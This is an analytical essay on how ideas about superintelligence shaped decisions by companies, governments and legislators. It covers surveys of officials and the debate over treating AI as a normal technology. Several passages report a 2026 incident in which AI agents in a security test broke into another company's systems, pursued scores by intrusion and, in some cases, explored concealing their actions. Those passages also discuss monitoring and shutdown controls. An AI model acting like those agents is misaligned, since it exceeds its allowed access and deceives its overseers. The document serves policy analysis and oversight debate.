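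The two governments could avoid this problem by listing events instead of technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI version might cover any agent that escapes its owner's control and enters computers in the other country, however intelligent it is. Bessent's own examples come close to this.

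Even a good list wouldn't ensure that either government would take the other's call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined even though both sides understood the term "balloon" the same way.

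## Did the conceptions change the decisions?

To tell whether an idea influenced a decision, we have to ask what the same people would have done if money, votes or rivalry had been their only motives. Washington and Beijing, for example, might well have set up an incident channel even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence, because AI agents had broken into other people's computers over the summer.

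### Eight decisions side by side

| Who | Conception | Where it came from | Decision | What money, votes or rivalry alone would have predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic | A catastrophe that careless rivals may cause | Bostrom's book, fear of Google and later of OpenAI | New laboratories, later some pauses | Ordinary start-ups, and pauses only after an accident |
| Sunak | A remote danger that a state should learn to measure | Three chief executives, scientists, intelligence agencies | A summit and a testing institute, but no law | An investment summit and no law |
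| Von der Leyen | Human-like reasoning within a year | Mostly company executives | A more flexible budget, a €200 billion AI plan | Much the same |
| American strategists | A prize for the first country to get there | Aschenbrenner, memories of the Manhattan Project | A proposed race that Congress hasn't funded, the Genesis Mission | More government AI projects |
| Zuckerberg | A personal assistant for everyone | Meta's own business | A new division and enormous spending | Heavy spending to catch OpenAI, perhaps less of it |
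| Trump | An impressive name for today's AI | Probably company advertising | The renaming order and a voluntary accord | A new name and voluntary promises |
| Sanders and Casar | A machine nobody can control | The 2025 Statement, the summer's incidents | A bill for a permanent ban | Taxes, break-ups and limits on data centres |
| Trump and Xi | A race to one, an industry to the other | Each government's existing policy | Talks and an incident channel | Something similar |

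The last column is partly guesswork, because anyone who knows what a politician did can usually think of a selfish reason for it. We can be more confident about people who explained themselves in private before deciding, or whose decision meant giving up money or power. A chief executive's claim to customers that his next model will be nearly superintelligent is much weaker evidence of what he believes.

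### Where the idea made a difference

OpenAI's founding is the clearest case of a conception changing a decision. Altman told Musk privately, months before the launch, that somebody other than Google should build AI first, and they then set up a non-profit, which gave them no shares to sell. If they had been driven only by ambition, they would probably have founded an ordinary start-up. But their motives were mixed. In the January 2016 email about becoming less open later, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

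Sunak's testing institute also needs the idea to explain it. His refusal to legislate, which Labour has continued, doesn't.

Anthropic's voluntary training delay belongs here too. The company's failed negotiations with the Pentagon in early 2026 are easier to misread. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the talks broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic put a government contract at risk for a principle it could have held without believing in superintelligence.

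The idea of superintelligence probably had more effect on how much Zuckerberg spent at Meta than on what he spent it on. It led Sanders and Casar to target a kind of machine instead of rich companies. But sponsors give up little by proposing a bill that can't pass, so the bill is weaker evidence of conviction than a delayed product.

The idea seems to have added little to the other four decisions. With the renaming order, the wish for a grander name seems to have come first.

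People acted on their ideas about superintelligence most readily when they had to give up little. OpenAI's founders gave up shares in a company that was not yet worth anything. OpenAI later broke its promise to give chips to the Superalignment team, which would have cost far more to keep.

### Ideas that guide choices

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that many conflicts come more from how leaders perceive a situation than from the situation itself. A government that sees a rival's arms build-up as aggression will respond differently from one that sees it as fear. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this to AI and argue that what decision-makers think about the technology matters as much as what it can do. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by two researchers in Georgetown University's government department, argues that most political leaders are badly placed to understand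 the technical issues behind predictions about AI. That gives a lot of influence to whoever explains the subject to them.

An idea can also change a law by changing the problem that legislators think they are solving. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the sponsor said the main problem was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators then removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

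The new definition of the problem therefore led to a different law. But the American Bail Coalition, which represents an industry the software threatened to replace, also strongly supported the bill. Both definitions suited the coalition, and legislators chose the one that could win votes.

The view that ideas guide choices explains OpenAI's founding best, because the founders' fears came before the company and shaped its legal form. It does not explain Altman's later retreat from supporting regulation.

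### Visions that coordinate people

Some researchers argue that a vision of the future can change what people do whether or not it is true. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call such visions sociotechnical imaginaries. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) quotes their definition, which begins "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures".

A shared story about superintelligence can give people a reason to bet on AI whether or not the story is true. Suppose an engineer, a pension fund and an energy minister each have to decide whether to bet on AI without knowing how it will turn out. If all three have heard the same story, the engineer expects the fund to pay for the work, the fund expects the engineer to do it, and the minister expects both to need electricity.

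The sociologist Jens Beckert calls such stories "fictional expectations". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies his term to AGI, and also claims that AGI isn't technically feasible. The argument doesn't depend on that claim, since a true story could attract money in the same way. Governments also find it harder to back out over time. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's study of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which describes a "lock-in" effect in which governments that have invested and made promises need a return and have to deliver something.

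This account fits Meta best. Zuckerberg couldn't know whether superintelligence was near, but he could see that rivals and researchers were behaving as if it were. A company that stayed out risked losing its best people. He also had a use for any spare computers, so he didn't need superintelligence to arrive soon.

This account fits the American commission's Manhattan Project for AGI less well, because commissioners from both parties shared that vision but it didn't persuade Congress. The account also has to be broadened to cover Sanders, because Jasanoff and Kim's definition refers to futures that people want. A feared future can also unite people, as it did the signatories of the 2025 Statement, but it doesn't give investors anything to invest in.

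### Talk that serves its users

*The Compulsory Imaginary* also examines who benefits from the vision. It treats Altman's line that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now" as more a moral claim than a forecast, because the line presents whoever builds that future as working for humanity instead of for a company.

In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work". He complains that American, British and European efforts to govern AI focus on speculative future systems. The British example is weaker than he suggests, since Britain's AI institute spends its time testing existing models. But companies and campaigners do choose how to present AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes them promoting economic, geopolitical and ethical framings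 of AI to American policymakers.

People can also express doubt about superintelligence to serve their own interests, as Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in a 2018 paper. Tobacco companies used doubt this way from the 1950s, when they fought regulation by insisting that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking causes cancer. Baum calls scepticism politicised when people express it for any purpose other than to understand the subject better. He took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and he found only hints of politicised scepticism at the time. He thought some AI academics might be protecting their field's reputation and funding. They had reason to worry, because Britain's Science Research Council slashed its support for AI after a critical report in 1973.

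Baum thought politicised doubt about superintelligence could work even better than doubt about tobacco. Scientists outside the tobacco industry could study smoking, but many of the people best able to judge the danger of superintelligence are those who would build it. He also thought a company might instead express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for nature.

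Baum's examples of sceptical executives included Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg. Seven years later, Schmidt co-wrote a strategy for deterring a race to superintelligence, and Zuckerberg announced that it was in sight. Baum mentions one observer's conjecture that Zuckerberg had played down the danger so that people would keep seeing software as friendly while Facebook was in trouble over fake news. By 2025 Meta was hiring researchers and buying chips, so enthusiasm served its interests better. This shift is what we would expect if executives choose their opinions to suit their companies, but an honest sceptic would also have changed his mind, because AI improved enormously in those seven years.

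Self-interest explains Trump's decisions best. He has called the danger a hoax and the technology super, and both positions suit a president who wants the industry to grow without voters blaming him for it. Self-interest is a poor explanation for the founders' private emails and Anthropic's delay.

If a company's warnings and reassurances both count as marketing, nothing it says can refute the self-interest account either. Baum did make one prediction we can check, that corporations that politicise scepticism would mainly cast doubt on the risks. Meta more or less fits, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning people about their own products, and self-interest explains that only if we assume they want to look responsible.

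### What legislators and officials believe

Very little research examines what legislators and officials think about superintelligence, and most of the available work is about AI in general. No published study seems to have traced a belief about superintelligence through to a vote or a budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, which announces a survey project, notes that few studies cover national security officials.

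The strongest design is a field experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received background on the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, which the researchers treat as equally effective. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) suggests that stories help legislators get up to speed quickly. However, the experiment measured engagement by clicks on links and by webinar sign-ups and attendance, so it doesn't show whether the emails changed any votes. The increases are also relative, so a 34% rise could mean four clicks per hundred emails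 instead of three.

Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of the 129 who took part, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Only about 2% of those invited replied, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Yet 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The surveys can't rule out other causes, but ChatGPT, which anyone could try, may well have changed more minds than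 any theory. Events may have had a similar effect in Congress. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links the recent interest in AI safety there to the summer's cyberattacks.

The evidence on members of Congress is mostly their public remarks. In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee on China that America was in two races, a familiar one for commercial dominance and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence (Beall, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson's suspicion that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped their control. He then warned that China was making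 an all-out push to dominate AGI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), using a story about losing control of machines to support an argument about rivalry with China.

Johnson's colleagues may not share his alarm. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an informal study from January 2026, found that few members took AGI seriously in their public statements, with no clear split between the parties. The scores are rough because one AI model searched for the statements and another scored them, and they don't measure views that members keep private. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an April 2026 press report from Rep. Min's office, describes some of the questions members asked at a more private meeting. They asked about officials putting sensitive data into chatbots, faked pornography, and whether an AI with moral scruples might stop American forces from using lethal force.

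Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closest to measuring beliefs about superintelligence directly. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. 63% of respondents expected something like AGI by 2032, with something like superintelligence about five years later. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that this would happen (quoted in Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), but a median of 33% doesn't support that description.

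Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they would accept. At one point the researchers make the stronger claim that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit. The 61% figure doesn't show this, because it also counts anyone whose estimate equals their limit, such as someone who would accept a 5% risk and estimates it at 5%.

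The respondents are also unusual, because 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, supported the survey. It also co-hosted the September 2025 forum on AGI at the Capitol that the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes. So a good part of what we know about officials' views comes from work that a campaigning organisation supported.

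Even if the respondents' answers are accurate, they don't seem to determine policy. Respondents leaned towards caution, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Some respondents have left government, so the disagreement may partly be between former and current officials. According to Cybersecurity Dive, respondents also worried that companies could shape their own rules because the government depends on the industry's expertise.

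In Britain, the evidence comes mostly from ControlAI. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, one of its campaigners recalls parliamentary staff predicting that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment that would make ministers consider superintelligence when they report on the possible causes of AI emergencies.

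ControlAI's briefings may have changed parliamentarians' minds, or those who agreed to meet may already have been worried. ControlAI could find out by randomly choosing which parliamentarians to approach first, then comparing how they speak and vote with how those it had not yet approached do.

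## Mistakes in the conceptions and what they could cost

Governments and companies are already acting on their ideas about superintelligence, so mistakes in those ideas can do harm. Six of the assumptions behind their decisions look doubtful. Most have an opposite that is also wrong, so a minister who gives up one error can easily fall into the other.

### A single finish line

Trump says that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Aschenbrenner expects the first country that reaches it to dominate the others. Some supporters of a ban assume something similar when they talk about a point of no return.

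AI progress so far has been uneven and doesn't look much like a race to a finish line. The models of late 2026 can help prove theorems that nobody had been able to prove, yet they still make basic errors in long projects. People can also lose control of AI gradually. *Engineering a Safer World* describes loss of control as an unfolding process, or even a vicious cycle. If a bank gives its fraud checks to an AI agent and then lays off the staff who understood them, its managers lose some control even if the agent is no smarter than the people it replaced.

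A government that sees superintelligence as a finish line may spend its money on reaching it first and neglect the security of hospitals that hackers can attack today. Or it may wait until someone announces a superintelligence before writing any rules. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the competition to a pentathlon, which nobody wins with a single sprint. He wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

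Gradual progress can still be very fast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, compares rapid growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but which nobody would want to ski down. If AI starts to automate AI research, a few months could matter a great deal, even if nobody can say when AI became superintelligent.

### Already here, or impossible

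Musk has credited "super intelligence" with a mathematical proof, and the US government now uses the term for spam filters. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026), a technology commentator says AI may already be smarter than any individual human. He also puts the chance of AI destroying humanity by 2050 at "literally zero", arguing that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will keep any one system in check. People who think superintelligence has already arrived may relax because they see no catastrophe, but they are judging the danger of superintelligence by the behaviour of chatbots.

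Other people conclude from a model's silly mistakes that superintelligence will never come. Both sides could learn from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Members of Kokotajlo's team wrote it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change the world much more slowly than the team does. They agreed that AI might soon beat human experts on nearly every existing test, but that in 2029 it might still occasionally fail to book a flight to Paris. A system with high test scores may therefore still be unable to do a job unsupervised, though its mistakes don't rule out a successor that can.

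The joint essay also predicted that AI would not be discovering new science on its own by early 2029. This year's results in mathematics make that prediction look too cautious.

A more philosophical argument that superintelligence is impossible is that intelligence has too many dimensions for anything to have more of it than we do. The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a man, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The joke is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

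A government that believes superintelligence already exists may conclude that it is harmless, and one that believes it is impossible won't hire anyone to watch for it.

### Assuming that the builder will be in control

Most arguments for racing depend on the assumption that the winner will control what it builds. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to race, modest doubt about that assumption reversed the best choice.

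There were good reasons for doubt in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's own report, summarised in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the company's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing systems and downloaded four private code repositories during a security test in July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* adds that some agents explored ways to alter or conceal what they were doing, and that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September.

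People who think leaders underrate the danger point out that these agents were clumsy, and OpenAI still took days to notice them. They argue that more capable agents will probably hide better, and that companies will probably give them more access. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

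Many security professionals attribute the same events to ordinary negligence. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and said the conditions differed from those in its normal products. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think anyone has solved the problem of controlling agents as they improve.

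Blaming a safety failure on negligence gives little reason to think racing is safe. OpenAI is among the richest AI companies and has employed safety researchers for years. If it skipped basic precautions in 2026, a laboratory that believes its country's fate depends on the next three months will probably skip more.

None of this shows that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. People who assume it can't be controlled may give up on restricted permissions, constant monitoring and automatic shutdowns. These measures could have stopped the July attack and might stop worse ones.

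### Waiting for malice or consciousness

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the fear that machines might "rise up, take over, and decide to wipe us all out" as a science fiction trope. That is a fair description of *Terminator*, but OpenAI's agents didn't rise up, and they needed neither anger nor an inner life to do what they did. Some of their tasks were effectively impossible, so they looked for other ways to get a good score, and Hugging Face was in the way.

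Hopes for superintelligence, like fears of it, can come from projecting human traits onto machines. In *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, Rafizadeh warns against projecting human drives for status and dominance. He then suggests that great intelligence may favour kindness, partly because the most intelligent people one meets tend to be kind, which is also a projection from humans to machines. If Bostrom is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, developers can't assume that a superintelligence will be either cruel or kind.

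Describing AI in human terms can mislead people who are quite sure the danger is real. After the July attack, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as three successive "secret AI civilizations". In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) endorses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint about this language. Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and wanted much better testing and containment.

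The language may also matter in court. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry that focusing on the models' behaviour will give OpenAI a defence, when investigators should be examining how managers set up the tests. This seems right, though the behaviour matters too, because other companies need to know what agents do under pressure. Investigators can study both without deciding what the models wanted.

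A legislator who confuses superintelligence with consciousness will ask whether a system is conscious before asking what it can access. An AI agent with the password to a power station's control system deserves attention whether or not it is conscious.

### Confusing intelligence with power

Rafizadeh, like Aschenbrenner, thinks AI could fit a century of progress into less than ten years. Both may underestimate how much of the work isn't thinking. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to design and eight to test on patients. An AI that designed it in an afternoon would save only two of the ten years. It might shorten the trials too, but patients would still need time to get better or worse.

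In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important property is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. On this view, a very capable system becomes dangerous only if it also acquires power, and people can intervene at that step, for example by giving an agent access only to what its task requires or by making its actions reversible.

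Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will forecast elections much better than a trained team of people, because so much depends on chance. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks this understates what intelligence can do. The group accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason why it should be at the human level. It notes that a sceptic in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, whom amateur "superforecasters" later beat.

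An intelligent system may also gain power more easily than a laboratory expects. The July agents had no bodies or money, but they got into another company's computers with credentials that somebody had left exposed.

A health minister who thinks intelligence can do anything may neglect the clinics that would have to test and deliver an AI's discoveries. Companies that believe the opposite, that a program without a body can't do much, are more likely to connect AI agents to bank accounts and factories without much thought.

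### Expecting a name or a definition to do the work

Trump's renaming order changed the words in federal documents but not what companies may build. It did make warnings about superintelligence harder for journalists to report. When Common Dreams covered Wang's warning, it had to explain that he didn't mean the president's new term for AI.

Legislators can make a subtler version of the mistake. The two published definitions in the Sanders bill might treat the same frontier model differently. Even with a perfect definition, an inspector wouldn't know what to check. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples from more ordinary laws. If a law classes all AI in insurance as "high-risk", it covers both software that refuses claims and software that only reads scanned forms. If a law only distinguishes "fully automated" decisions from those that aren't, a company has little reason to invent better kinds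 of oversight in between.

Companies can also redesign or rename a product to avoid a category. But laws need definitions, and governments can't wait for philosophers to agree on what "intelligence" means before regulating. They can usually do better by listing the events a law covers, as with the US-China incident channel, and they can add a deadline, such as 72 hours for reporting a break-in by an AI agent.

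### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the making of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through society. Each stage has its own delays, so a sudden advance in AI methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

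*AI as Normal Technology*, as published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, reports that most of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, relied on decades-old statistical methods. There are good reasons to adopt AI cautiously. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

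Narayanan gives a newer example in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026). He says AI now writes most software, yet the number of software engineers is still growing. He divides their work roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something a person is accountable for. If AI did the writing instantly and nothing else changed, a job that took three weeks would still take two.

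Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor preparing society to absorb harm (resilience) over limiting who can have powerful AI ("nonproliferation"). When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, so they would put more effort into email filters and staff training. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological weapons.

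The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that because open models trail the best closed ones by months, a restriction provides only months of delay unless the government also restricts open models and perhaps even where researchers may travel. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful almost everywhere, so restricting AI would mean giving up much more than restricting nuclear technology does.

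There is a precedent for regretting such controls. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the main weakness of resilience is that governments rarely pay for it. Resilience requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of hospitals and schools to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

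### What their critics say

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong users. Hospitals took years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without institutional approval. AI laboratories matter even more because they face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and can adopt a new one the day it is ready. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while hospitals were still deciding which AI tools to buy.

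The critics also doubt that ordinary security will keep working. A good password protects you from a common fraudster but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies know this, so they also check whether their own staff are loyal. For an AI developer, the equivalent is alignment. Kokotajlo's group values control measures mainly because they give developers more time to solve alignment.

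Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero, as astronomers' measurements did for an asteroid in 2025. The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020 many sensible people thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about. The example relies on hindsight, and the group also mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. Still, we shouldn't plan as though a risk were zero when we don't know whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor don't ignore the risk, since they recommend early warning systems.

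*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes their reasoning but shares some of their conclusions. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that because AI isn't normal, Western countries shouldn't slow their defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

In the 2025 joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also accepted that their view would have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people do arrived within ten years. The three AI 2027 contributors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the arrival of such AI.

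The attack on Hugging Face did not fit the normal-technology view well. Slow adoption offered no protection, because the agents escaped during testing, before any customer had adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how fast AI could improve in some fields, such as hacking. They now want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

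They think their claim that warning signs would appear early has also held up. The agents became famous while they were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. That is encouraging, but we would not have heard about any agents that covered their tracks well.

Judging by the evidence from 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right about how slowly AI changes jobs and institutions, though their critics are right that we can infer little from this about what happens inside a laboratory.

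### Whether the talk concentrates power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the idea of superintelligence encourages policies that give a few organisations more power. Comparing powerful AI to a bomb makes it seem sensible to restrict it to a handful of companies and have the government watch them. Those companies then face less competition, a flaw in one widely used model becomes a flaw in thousands of products, and outside researchers lose the access they need to find such flaws. This argument is separate from the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which the Zurich experiments did not support.

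The charge is partly right. Licences tend to favour large companies, since a $10 million compliance bill hardly affects a firm with $50 billion in revenue but could close a start-up. The proposed Manhattan Project for AGI would have given AI companies public money, and the White House accord largely leaves them to supervise themselves.

But the same idea led Sanders to propose stopping those companies, and Zuckerberg uses it to argue that everybody should have powerful AI. Power would be fairly concentrated even without this idea, because frontier training takes so many chips. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) points out that nuclear weapons and the internet began in government, while private companies play a much larger part in AI.

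Many people who fear superintelligence, including OpenAI's founders, also fear concentration of power, and *AI 2027* warns of both. It helps to check which companies a proposal would bind. A limit on the largest training runs would bind the companies already in front, while an expensive licence for every developer would mainly hold back those trying to catch up.

### Strict or light policy, with superintelligence near or far

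Policymakers can't wait for these disputes to be settled. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) expects them to make decisions while still uncertain whether AI is a normal technology or a route to autonomous systems that people may not be able to control.

Suppose "near" means within about five years and "far" means several decades away. A strict policy includes licences, limits on training and restrictions on open models, while a light one relies on existing law and voluntary promises. Each of the four combinations of timing and policy has a drawback.

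| | Superintelligence near | Superintelligence far |
|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | Useful products come later, and officials and licensed companies gain a lot of power. If other countries carry on, the delay may be short. | People wait longer for medicines and better software and get little safety in return. Big companies face fewer rivals. |
| Light policy | People may lose control of AI permanently, or one company or government may dominate everyone else. | Fraud, hacking and job losses do more damage than they need to, and governments learn little about the models. |

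The two mistakes could do very unequal amounts of harm, which is the usual argument for a strict policy. In an invented example, a strict policy always does 1 unit of harm. A light policy leads to 50 units if superintelligence is near and none if it is far off, and strictness would prevent half of those 50. The strict policy is then better if the chance that superintelligence is near is above 4%. But if strictness would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the chance has to be above 20%. Whether the policy would work therefore matters as much as the date. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly object that nobody knows any of these numbers, but a government that chooses the light policy is also guessing.

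Several measures are worth having in at least three of the four cases, and both camps endorsed most of them in the joint essay. Independent testers can catch a model that helps fraudsters or evades its overseers. Mandatory incident reporting gives early warning if superintelligence is near, and it helps other companies fix the same fault even if superintelligence is far off. Better laboratory security makes it harder for spies to break in and for AI agents to escape. Legal protection for whistleblowers costs very little, and hiring government experts who can interpret test results costs very little compared with a ban or a catastrophe.

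These measures aren't enough by themselves if superintelligence is near, because a test is useless unless somebody can stop a company that fails it. Some other measures help in one future and do harm in the other. Releasing models openly spreads power and helps defenders if AI stays normal, but nobody could recall an open model that turned out to be uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release for now, as long as governments are ready to change course.

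Governments could say in advance what would make them change policy. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, the development Kokotajlo's group fears most. Outside evaluators could measure how much of a laboratory's research its models do without human help, and a law could make stricter rules take effect when that share passes a set level.
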